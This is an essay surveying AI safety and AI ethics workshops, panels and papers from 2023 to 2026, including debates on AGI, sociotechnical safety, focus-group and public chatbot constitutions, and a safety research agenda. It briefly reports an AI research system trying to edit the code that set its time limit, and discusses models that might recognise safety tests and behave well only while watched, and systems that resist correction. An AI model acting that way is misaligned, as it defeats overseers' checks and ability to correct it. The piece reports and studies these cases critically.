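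Evans asked what a model can work out without chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that it writes before answering and that an overseer can read. In *Taken out of Context* (2023), he and his co-authors trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training included no examples of Pangolin's answers. When they later addressed the model as Pangolin, it sometimes replied in German, but only after training on many rewordings of the same facts. Larger models did better.

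The experiment is harmless, but a model that can act on something it read in training, without mentioning it, might also recognize a safety test and behave well until the test is over. The ability had clear limits at the time. In a companion study, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time. FATE researchers had no equivalent worry in 2023, so this was probably the most demanding talk for them.

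### The 2023 panel

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, moderated an hour-long panel with David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman. NeurIPS's entry for the *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023) gives the names and a video but no question or summary, so the organizers' reasons for bringing the panellists together have to be inferred from the panellists' work.

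Three of the panelists study how models work internally or how training shapes them. Bau, at Northeastern University, had located where a model stores a fact and edited that fact. Grosse, of the University of Toronto and Anthropic, had estimated which training documents most influenced a given answer. Biderman's organization, EleutherAI, had released sixteen models with 154 checkpoints saved during the training of each, so anyone could study how abilities develop. Prabhakaran, of Google, was the panel's FATE researcher and lead author of the paper on human rights and AI that the organizers recommended in later calls.

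Judging by the selection, the organisers seem to have hoped that transparency would be common ground. It was also a potential source of disagreement, because openness helps attackers in much the same way as it helps outside auditors. Biderman's practice was to publish everything, while the poster by Chan, Krueger and colleagues was about the dangers of downloadable models.

### Culture, law and experiments in 2024

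The 2024 speakers' work was closer to deployed products. Rida Qadri and colleagues had published *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of text-to-image models with participants from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. The participants served as experts on their own cultures, so they could identify problems that a test based on a fixed list of stereotypes would miss. They recognized an outsider's view of South Asia in the images and connected it with the marginalization they already experienced.

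Been Kim, of Google DeepMind, had co-written two of the papers on interpretability in SoLaR's reference list. One found that popular ways of explaining a model's decisions may fail to reveal that the model relies on an irrelevant clue if the user doesn't already suspect it. Peter Henderson, of Princeton, spoke on law and co-wrote a spotlight paper in the same programme on whether machine unlearning really removes dangerous knowledge.

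Kirk reported on two randomized trials inside the British government. Researchers in such trials randomly assign who uses an AI system, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the system. These trials largely meet Raji's demand for evidence about people. Researchers can ethically test whether a chatbot changes volunteers' opinions, but they cannot let a random half of them try to build a weapon.

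### Is it responsible to pursue AGI?

NeurIPS announced the 2024 panel as a discussion of whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing "AGI-like, more capable and more general-purpose" language models. The organizers called the topic extremely timely because several leading laboratories had made building such models their explicit goal. The SoLaR website listed Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune as panelists, with Jakob Foerster apparently as moderator.

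NeurIPS lists a video of the panel, but there seems to be no transcript or written summary. The closest thing to an attendee's account is a podcast episode, muckrAIkers' *NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped* (2024), recorded eight days later. Its hosts, Jacob Haimes and Igor Krawczuk, called the panel "spicy" and spent almost 17 minutes on it, more than on any other item. Haimes had a poster at the same workshop, and in *Understanding AI World Models w/ Chris Canal* he describes muckrAIkers as a critical look at AI news. The show notes for *NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped* do not record who said what. The positions described here come from what the panellists published before and after the event, and the panellists may have argued differently in Vancouver.

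Bengio and Mitchell had already taken opposite sides in a public dispute. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models that Mitchell had co-written. She and her co-authors replied that the letter focused on imagined future risks and overlooked what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They wanted regulation too, starting with a requirement to disclose what goes into a model.

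Two months after the panel, Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set out her fullest case against AGI in a position paper written with fifteen others. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people who say "AGI" seem to share a goal but mean different things by it. A vague goal also leads to bad science, because nobody can say which result would count against a claim of progress. The goal can also seem purely technical even though it involves choices about what is worth automating.

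The other three traps are about who chooses the goals. A field may adopt a goal because of funding and luck instead of merit, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call a goal lottery. They use "generality debt" for putting off decisions about what a system is for, on the expectation that it will be able to do everything. When a few companies set a goal, most of the people it will affect have no say. The paper's alternative is many specific goals, chosen by more kinds of people. Mitchell and two co-authors also defended the paper in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*

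Medicine has advanced even though "health" is vague, so the vagueness of "AGI" need not prevent progress. A more serious objection to Mitchell's side is that laboratories may build very general systems whether or not researchers like the word, and people who refuse to discuss AGI may have little to offer when such systems arrive. But regulators don't need the word to assess these systems. They can test whether a system can break into a bank without help, whereas they mostly can't test whether it is AGI. Mitchell's side can therefore still say plenty about dangerous capabilities, regardless of when very general systems arrive.

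Bengio's objection to AGI is about control. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a summary of a panel in Davos a month after SoLaR, reports that he called for regulation and massive investment in safety alongside work on capability. These are conditions for going ahead, so his position leaves more room for developing AGI than Mitchell's does. If somebody showed that a general system would stay under human control, Bengio would lose his main reason for restraint, but Mitchell would still ask who had chosen the goal.

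His technical proposal is "scientist AI", which he was still presenting in January 2026 on a panel covered by Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*. Such a system would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could also use it to supervise an AI agent, by blocking any action a for which

P(harm | a, D) > ε

where D is the available evidence and ε is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how large ε may be. Those are the questions that FATE researchers ask about every automated decision, and a better estimate of P does not answer them.

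RCR Wireless reports that Bengio draws a comparison with nuclear arms control to answer the usual objection to restraint, that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will get there first. He argues that the United States and China both stand to lose from an uncontrolled system, so once they understand this they have a reason to agree on limits. The comparison depends on each side being able to check the other. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a government that expects cheating will race even if it would prefer a treaty. The panel that RCR Wireless describes ended by asking whether AI development should slow down, and the audience was split.

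Clune has done the most of the three to bring about general AI. In 2019 he proposed that researchers build "AI-generating algorithms", which would design their own models, learning methods and training tasks. In 2024 he, Foerster and four others presented *The AI Scientist*, a system that designs machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes the papers, at a cost of less than $15 per paper. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to change the code that set the limit, a small real example of the problem that the household robot had illustrated in theory.

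Clune does not dismiss such cases. In his lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, he tells students that he takes AI safety seriously and that algorithms of this kind raise their own safety issues. He refers them to a paper on managing AI risks that he wrote with Bengio, Krueger and others, in which they write that governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable models. His record therefore suggests a qualified yes to the organizers' question, that the work should continue as long as governments are able to halt it. A critic can reply that governments do not have that ability yet, and that each success in automating research leaves less time to develop it.

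### When alignment is not enough

SoLaR listed no panel for 2025, but Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, took the question further. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit, Krueger and three others, explains why people could lose their say over the future even if developers solve the control problem and every AI system does what its owner wants.

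The talk argues that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these institutions need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, emigrate or refuse orders. If AI does the work, that need weakens. A state that gets its revenue from automated industry can ignore its citizens, as some oil states do, and companies that grow rich from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and culture. Each step may be profitable and legal, and none requires an AI system to rebel. The talk's title applies "power-seeking", a term safety researchers normally use for machines, to institutions and states.

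People could resist. They would still have votes and could own shares in the automated economy, and each might have an AI adviser to warn them. Norway has grown rich on oil and remained a democracy. Duvenaud and his co-authors can answer that Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, and that rights last only while someone with power has a reason to respect them. Nobody has tested the mechanism at this scale, so the case rests on historical analogy. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* quotes him as saying that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which human interests are respected after AGI. He concluded that several disciplines had to build a new field of research.

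This was the safety talk closest to FATE, whose researchers have long studied how institutions use technology to gain power over people. They would probably object to its treating this as a future problem, since they see it happening already. The day before, in a main-conference talk at COLM, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had asked researchers worried about present harms and those worried about extinction to see each other's progress as their own. *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a response from CNTR at Brown University, objected that billionaires fund work on existential risk while American budget cuts fall hardest on the institutions that do sociotechnical research. It added, "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them." However, CNTR welcomed a new five-year, $500 million programme by ten philanthropic leaders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

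In 2026, staff and leaders of AI laboratories also publicly asked for a slower pace, which brought them closer to Bengio's conditions. Their request did not address Mitchell's objection, because a company can slow down and still keep AGI as its goal.

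## The 2023 Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety

The Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety took place at Stanford University on 16 and 17 November 2023, a month before the first SoLaR workshop. It was smaller than SoLaR, addressed many of the same questions, and was not part of a conference. The organizers invited twelve papers and gave each one an hour and a named discussant, who responded to the paper in front of the audience. Two Stanford doctoral students then wrote a public report on the talks and the objections to them.

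The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Stanford's ethics-focused McCoy Center, and the Australian National University's MINT Lab hosted the workshop. Seth Lazar, the philosopher who runs the MINT Lab, organized it with Anne Newman of the McCoy Center and Vanessa Parli. Northwestern University had held a comparable meeting in July, where 32 scholars discussed how to measure the safety of AI systems (CASMI, *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*).

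### What the organizers meant by "sociotechnical"

In their announcement, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Stanford HAI), the organizers noted that progress in language models had drawn attention to technical methods for aligning them. They wanted safety research also to consider the social systems that AI is always part of. Lazar explained why in his opening remarks, which Valenzuela and Harding (2024) summarize in their report, also titled *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. He said that "safety" is a normative goal, so somebody has to decide what it should mean. He thought the best hope of deciding well was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

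If a chatbot refuses to answer medical questions, an engineer can count the refusals and check that they follow the company's policy. But whether refusing is safe also depends on whether the person asking can afford a doctor, and on whether the company wrote the policy to protect patients or to avoid lawsuits.

*Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), a paper for policymakers from the research institute Data & Society, adds that people who look only at the technical system will tend to think that responsibility ends with it.

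### Twelve papers and twelve discussants

Stanford HAI's *November 16 Agenda* and *November 17 Agenda* pair the speakers and discussants as follows.

| Speaker | Subject | Discussant |
|---|---|---|
| Shazeda Ahmed, UCLA | AI safety as a community | Alan Chan, Mila |
| Shiri Dori-Hacohen, Connecticut | Alignment beyond AI | Alondra Nelson, Institute for Advanced Study |
| Mark Riedl, Georgia Tech | Alignment with social norms | Jonathan Stray, Berkeley |
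| Marie-Therese Png, Oxford | Safety and geopolitics | Yonadav Shavit, OpenAI |
| Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face | Evaluating social impact | Sanmi Koyejo, Stanford |
| Rishi Bommasani, Stanford | Transparency of foundation models | Tyna Eloundou, OpenAI |
| Shalaleh Rismani, Mila | Hazard analysis | Julian Michael, New York University |
| Tegan Maharaj, Toronto | Mapping risks by simulation | Deborah Raji |
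| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | Why safety needs inclusion | Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Edinburgh |
| Iason Gabriel and Nahema Marchal, Google DeepMind | STELA | Meg Young, Data & Society |
| Deep Ganguli, Anthropic | Collective Constitutional AI | Ting-An Lin, Stanford |
| Nathan Lambert, Allen Institute for AI | Training on human feedback | Kristian Lum, Chicago |

A discussant has to study a paper that somebody else picked and respond to it in public, whereas a fairness researcher at a poster session can walk past every poster on alignment. Several of the Stanford pairs brought together people from very different institutions. Bommasani's abstract used GPT-4 as its example of how little the public knows about a powerful model, and the discussant worked for OpenAI, which made GPT-4. Young, from an institute that often criticizes technology companies, responded to researchers from one of them.

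The format had drawbacks. The workshop covered 12 papers in two days, whereas the first SoLaR had 60 in one, and doctoral students unknown to the organizers could not submit work. Valenzuela and Harding mostly attribute objections to "the audience", so readers cannot tell which came from the discussants or whether a discussant persuaded a speaker.

### Ahmed on the AI safety community

Ahmed opened with a study of AI safety researchers. She called them an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

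Ahmed said that online community-building, forecasting, research and prizes keep the community going. Members discuss ideas on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, which accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts and so works somewhat like a journal. 80,000 Hours gives career advice. Members also forecast AI progress on sites such as Metaculus. A forecast that powerful systems are close gives people a reason to join, especially when progress then beats the forecast. Company laboratories and nonprofits produce research, and organizations offer large prizes, though Ahmed thought prizes probably mattered least. The next speaker, Dori-Hacohen, had won one of these prizes at the NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety (Stanford HAI's *Speakers*).

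The published version, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, also discusses the community's funding. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, financed many of the community's projects through the Future Fund of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but the community kept its influence on policy.

A closed network can still reach true conclusions, so none of this shows that the community's claims are wrong. It does suggest that mistakes could survive, because outside criticism will arrive late if the same circle recruits researchers, funds them and judges their work. However, FATE also has its own founding texts and flagship conference, and Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to study other communities in depth, so their paper cannot show that safety is more closed than comparable fields.

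Participants pointed out that neither community is uniform and that "long-term" is a poor label for the many safety researchers who had turned to risks they expected within five to ten years. Ahmed said FATE could learn from how the safety community builds itself up. Lazar thought President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two weeks earlier, had taken an approach based on existential risk that might help resolve the factional dispute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

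### What happens to people an objective leaves out

Hadfield-Menell based his talk, *You Can't Have AI Safety Without Inclusion*, on a proof from an earlier paper. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an incomplete description of what they want. Its example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system's objective includes only the first two, partly because well-being is hard to measure. In the model, the total value of all four rises for a while, levels off and then falls.

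The model represents the world as a list s of L numbers, one for each thing the person cares about. U(s) is the value of the whole list to the person. Resources are limited, which is expressed as the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. Both U and C increase whenever any number in the list does, so improving one thing eventually means giving up some of another. Each number has a floor, b. The robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only J of the numbers, where J is smaller than L.

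For the talk, Hadfield-Menell changed what the numbers stand for. Instead of several things that one person values, they become the interests of several people, and the mathematics stays the same. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe share 12 units of something, and that each values a share at its square root. An equal division gives them 4 units each, for a total value of

√4 + √4 + √4 = 6

If the system's objective counts only Ana and Ben, the best division for them is 6, 6 and 0, for a total of

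√6 + √6 + √0 ≈ 4.9

Ana and Ben gain about 0.45 each and Chloe loses 2. As long as Chloe has anything left, the system can raise its score by moving a little of it to Ana or Ben. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalizes this: if the system settles at a final state, everything the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this result is not always bad. If Ana had started with 11 units, Ben with 1 and Chloe with none, the total value would have been about 4.3, so the division into 6, 6 and 0 would have been an improvement. The stronger claim, that the outcome can become arbitrarily bad, needs two more conditions.

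The first condition is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The second is that at least one of the neglected things has a low enough minimum value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when both conditions hold, maximizing any proxy of this kind eventually brings the true value down to u or lower, for any u. They also proved that, conversely, if the guarantee holds for every such proxy, the sets must be compact.

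In the example, Chloe's floor of 0 limits the damage. Suppose instead that the system can push her into debt without limit, and that each unit of debt lowers her value by 1. If she owes 100, Ana and Ben have 56 each and the total value is about −85. If she owes 1,000, it is about −955. Ana and Ben gain less and less value from each extra unit, while Chloe keeps losing value at the same rate.

Some people in the audience doubted that the result applies to real systems, because it treats the features as independent, while real people's interests overlap. If Ana is Chloe's sister and gives Chloe's share half the weight of her own, a system that serves only Ana and Ben will divide the units into about 5.3, 5.3 and 1.3. Chloe still does badly, but the total value of the three shares is about 5.8, much closer to 6. An excluded group has some protection if the included group cares about its welfare,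 but this does little for people whom the system's users never meet.

The objection does not refute the formal result, however. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume additive separability, meaning that the total is a sum of separate contributions, only in a set of conditions sufficient for compactness, and their main theorem doesn't require it. The theorem does require that the system can always increase what it counts by taking from what it ignores, and sometimes this is impossible. For example, a recommender that drives away everyone who makes videos will have nothing to show the viewers it was meant to please.

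Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything its objective doesn't include. Chloe would then keep her 4 units, but if she had started with nothing, she would still have nothing, so a FATE researcher could object that the rule protects existing inequality. Another is to let people revise the objective regularly to include whatever matters most at the time. With square roots, an extra unit is worth most to whoever has least, so as soon as Chloe's share shrank, the revised objective would include her. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. Safety researchers already study the last condition as the problem of systems that resist correction.

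Png argued in her talk that a few companies and states control AI and rely on cheap labour in poorer countries whose people have little say in what counts as a risk. She wanted affected communities to help design and govern the technology. The audience asked who is qualified to join such discussions, and how to keep long consultations from delaying justice. Counting only current users would be a mistake, because a system may affect people who do not yet have access to it. Png acknowledged that it is unclear whom to engage in many of the countries that now have no power.

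### STELA: rules from focus groups

Two talks dealt with practical ways to include more people. Gabriel and Marchal presented STELA, a method for writing a chatbot's rules with communities that developers usually leave out. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, recruited 44 Americans for eight focus groups, two each for women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans. (Valenzuela and Harding describe the groups as in-person, but they met by video.)

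The method has four stages. First, experts on hate speech listed themes for each community, and the researchers had a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot to produce conversations on those themes. They kept ambiguous examples because clear-cut ones, such as slurs, need no discussion. Next, participants rated each conversation on a seven-point scale, discussed it in a 90-minute session with a professional moderator, and rated it again. Two researchers then turned the comments into 38 rules. Finally, four outside experts checked whether the rules were faithful to what the participants had said.

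In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate. When the chatbot learns that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, it says the user no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant would have preferred the chatbot to admit that it could not tell and to refer the user to someone who could. Comments like these led to rules against making assumptions about the user.

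Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with rules that developers had published for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, placing some rules in more than one. Each figure is a category's share of all the labels that a ruleset received.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
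| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The participants wanted a chatbot to be even-handed, back up its statements with sources and admit uncertainty, while developers were more concerned with preventing harmful statements. Part of this difference comes from how the rules were categorised. Bergman and colleagues put a STELA rule against prejudice under impartiality, but their definition of harmlessness includes avoiding harmful stereotypes, so similar rules could end up in different categories.

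Existential risk appears only in Claude's rules, and the participants never raised it. This is weak evidence of what they care about, because all the conversations they discussed were about toxic speech. The moderator asked which themes were missing in each community's first session, but people who have spent an hour on stereotypes will probably suggest other stereotypes. To learn what marginalized communities think about privacy or the loss of human control, researchers would have to show them examples of those too.

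The audience questioned the study's legitimacy because a leading AI company had run it and researchers rather than community members had written the rules. Some thought advocacy groups should have taken part, and others asked why these four groups were included and the white working class was not. Gabriel and Marchal accepted that there are good reasons to doubt whether private companies should run democratic processes at all. They were also cautious about advocacy groups, which know a lot about particular communities but have limits of their own. STELA produced a set of rules, but the paper doesn't test whether a chatbot trained on them would behave differently. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) cites STELA among the precedents for a health chatbot benchmark that community members helped create.

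### Collective Constitutional AI: rules from a vote

Ganguli's project did include training a model. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a chatbot on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A language model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and developers train the chatbot on those choices instead of on human ratings. Anthropic's researchers had written Claude's constitution themselves. For the new project, they worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask the public which principles to include.

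Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, leaving 275 statements.

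To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants into groups by how they had voted, and it found two. For each statement s, the measure multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A statement supported by 95% of one group and 50% of the other scores only 0.475, even if it has a large majority overall. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This made the effective threshold 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly missed it.

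About half of the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. STELA's participants had also asked for impartiality, which Bergman and colleagues did not find in Claude's published rules. The two studies used quite different methods, so their agreement is better evidence of this gap than either study provides alone.

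Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, on a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. Valenzuela and Harding add that the differences were fairly small.

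The human ratings are harder to interpret. Raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models differed on another score by a barely significant margin, but Huang and colleagues call that score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model did better. The public model was also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions across the whole spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. It was more willing to answer questions about factual controversies. For example, it explained the scientific consensus when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

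The audience's main worry was that accepting only rules with broad consensus would favour majority views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this worry, because a large majority cannot outvote a group that strongly disagrees. But it protects only groups that the software detects. The software will place a community that makes up 3% of the sample in one of the two large groups, however united that community is. And a demand that matters greatly to a disadvantaged group will fail if everyone else rejects it, which is often when a minority needs protection. The audience also asked whether developers should train several models for people who disagree, and how citizens could challenge a chatbot's constitution as they challenge a country's, through lawsuits or civil disobedience.

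Huang and colleagues also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without the filter had produced poor data. The filter excluded the kind of people Png's audience had worried about, those whom a technology may affect before they know much about it. The researchers also did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, which was still an open question when *C3AI* (2025) took it up.

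Lambert questioned the stage at which both projects intervene. Training on human feedback assumes, among other things, that people's preferences are stable and don't depend on context, and that developers can add up different people's preferences on a single scale. Companies keep most of their preference models secret, so outsiders can hardly test these assumptions. Many participants thought that such training comes too late in a model's development. The hosts explain in the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* that this training may not remove biases a model has already learned from its original training text. The stereotype test is some evidence that late changes can help, since the two models differed only in the constitution.

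### Hazard analysis from systems safety

Rismani borrowed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from engineers who work on physical systems such as aircraft. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what information flows back, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

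For example, in a hospital that uses software to recommend drug doses, the loss to prevent is injury to a patient. The software advises a doctor, the doctor decides, and nurses report the effects. One unsafe action would be for the doctor to approve a dose based on an old record of the patient's weight. The analysts then ask how that could happen. The screen might not show the date of the record, or the hospital might have given doctors so many patients that nobody checks it. Testing the software's accuracy would reveal neither problem.

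Rismani and her colleagues extended the method to machine learning and tried it on a text-to-image model, linear regression and reinforcement learning, in creative work and medicine. They found functional, social and ethical hazards in how models, users and development teams interact. The method suits both communities because "loss" can mean a patient's death, a discriminatory decision or a system that escapes its operators' control.

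The discussion identified three limits of STPA. First, it deals mainly with mistakes, and Rismani agreed that security methods usually suit deliberate misuse better, although analysts can treat some misuse as a failure of control. Second, analysts need some control over the system and must know in advance which losses they care about, both of which are difficult with a chatbot. The dosing software has one job, while a chatbot may get questions about doses, divorce and explosives, and no list of losses will cover every conversation. Third, a team that finishes the analysis may wrongly believe that it has covered everything. Analysts could repeat the analysis whenever users find a new purpose for the chatbot, but they would then learn about some losses only after they had happened. The method should work better when a company uses a chatbot for one purpose, such as booking appointments.

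Maharaj's approach, deep risk mapping, is meant to find risks that nobody has listed. Researchers use deep learning to train a simulation of a population of individual agents, then watch what emerges. Her case study compared methods of COVID-19 contact tracing. Audience members worried that formalizing social concepts too early can oversimplify them. Their example was intersectionality, the idea that someone who belongs to two disadvantaged groups may suffer in ways that cannot be predicted from either group's experience alone.

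### The report's conclusion and the FAccT session of 2024

Valenzuela and Harding end by asking for progress on technical and non-technical questions at the same time, and report a shared view that the best chance of making AI safer is to "widen the coalition" working on it. Speakers gave more specific advice. Bommasani, who helped rate AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency, urged developers to work more closely with regulators and with the companies that use their models. No developer in the ratings had disclosed the effects of its flagship model on the people who use it. Without this information, he argued, the public cannot tell at what stage of a model's development to intervene.

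In June 2024, the FAccT conference in Rio de Janeiro, where Huang and colleagues also published their paper, included a session called *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?* Its thirteen presenters included Ahmed, Rismani and Kasirzadeh, who had been at the Stanford workshop, and Joshua Kroll, who had been on the Safe ML list and on a panel at Minding the Gap in 2019. The presenters wanted to make room for fields such as systems safety engineering and labour studies, which had received less attention than alignment or existential risk.

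The presenters used Lazar's term but gave it a narrower meaning. Their programme "focuses on current, actual, societal harms", and they described AI safety as a social, organizational, political and cultural problem rather than a technical or mathematical one. Lazar had given deep technical work equal importance. At the same conference, he taught a tutorial with Hadfield-Menell and two others on how AI agents work and how they might affect society. In May 2025 he led a retreat on the Australian coast, where the working definition of AI safety was the effort to understand and reduce severe risks from advanced systems, especially those that operate with little human oversight (MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus*). Research on how a welfare agency's software treats claimants would have been much more central to the FAccT session's idea of sociotechnical AI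 safety than to the retreat's.

Some safety researchers would rather not broaden the meaning of "safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that preventing this and making banks' AI lend fairly should have different names. Harding, a co-author of the Stanford report, later co-wrote *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which challenges this position. The paper distinguishes the concept that safety researchers think they use from the one that guides what they count as safety work, and argues that the second already includes FATE subjects such as algorithmic bias and misinformation. Even if that is right about usage, Yudkowsky could reply that the usage is a mistake. The definition matters in practice because governments were setting up AI safety institutes at the time, and an institute's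 definition of safety affects whether it will pay for an audit of bank loans.

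## The research agenda on language-model safety by SoLaR's organizers

In April 2024, four months after the first SoLaR workshop, Usman Anwar, David Krueger and about three dozen co-authors published a research agenda, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024). It describes 18 obstacles and lists more than 200 research questions about them in a main text of about 100 pages. The agenda had 42 authors by September, when it appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

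### Shared people, but no sign of a shared origin

Six of the agenda's 42 authors helped organize SoLaR in 2023 or 2024. Anwar, Krueger and Alan Chan served in both years, Jakob Foerster only in 2023, and Yejin Choi and Abulhair Saparov only in 2024. They made up four of the twelve organizers in 2023 and five of the twelve in 2024. Anwar is the agenda's first author, Saparov made a major contribution, and the other four had advisory roles.

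Su Lin Blodgett and Maarten Sap, the organizers closest to FATE, are not among the authors. The authors closest to that community are probably Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who later co-wrote the 2026 study of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, both of whom were advisers. Kasirzadeh, Chan and another author, Tegan Maharaj, had taken part in the Stanford workshop of November 2023. The notice for Anwar's BuzzRobot talk, *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging*, lists the co-authors' fields as language processing, machine learning, AI safety and AI ethics. Krueger and Anwar's own description, which leaves out ethics, fits the list of names better.

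Some people worked on both the agenda and the workshop, but there is no evidence that one came out of the other. Krueger (2024) announced the agenda on the AI Alignment Forum on 6 June, in a post co-written with Anwar. The post credits Anwar, then a second-year doctoral student, with conceiving and leading the project, and does not mention SoLaR.

Some work from the first SoLaR did reach the agenda. Anton Korinek, who had spoken there about economic disruption, was a major contributor to it. Anwar and colleagues also cite the paper on low-resource languages that won the workshop's award, though the six organizers could easily have known about that paper without the workshop.

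The agenda's influence on SoLaR is easier to see. The workshop cited it in its 2024 and 2025 calls for papers as an example of work on "safety, robustness, and alignment". In 2025 the workshop put that topic in its track for mathematical and computational papers, although the largest of the agenda's three groups of questions is sociotechnical.

### From a problem to a list of questions

Anwar and colleagues put seven of the 18 challenges under scientific understanding of language models, six under methods for developing and deploying them, and five under sociotechnical challenges. By a count of the list on the *Foundational Challenges* website, these groups contain 67, 63 and 83 questions respectively.

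All the challenges follow much the same pattern. The researchers explain why a gap in knowledge makes it harder to show that a model is safe, split the gap into smaller problems, and describe what earlier studies found and where they fall short. They end each challenge with a short summary and a numbered list of questions, nearly all of which refer back to the discussion behind them. Each question should be roughly big enough for a dissertation. The researchers wrote mainly for people new to machine-learning research, but they wrote the sociotechnical part for a wider audience.

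Anwar and colleagues define alignment and safety more narrowly than their list of challenges suggests. They call a system aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. If a company deliberately designed a chatbot to get money out of lonely people, the chatbot would be aligned, and the harm would not count against its safety because the company planned it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety leaves out intentional harm and that alignment with a developer does not address conflicts between developers and everyone else, but they still devote one challenge to malicious use and another to whose values a model should follow.

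### Safe agents in unsafe groups

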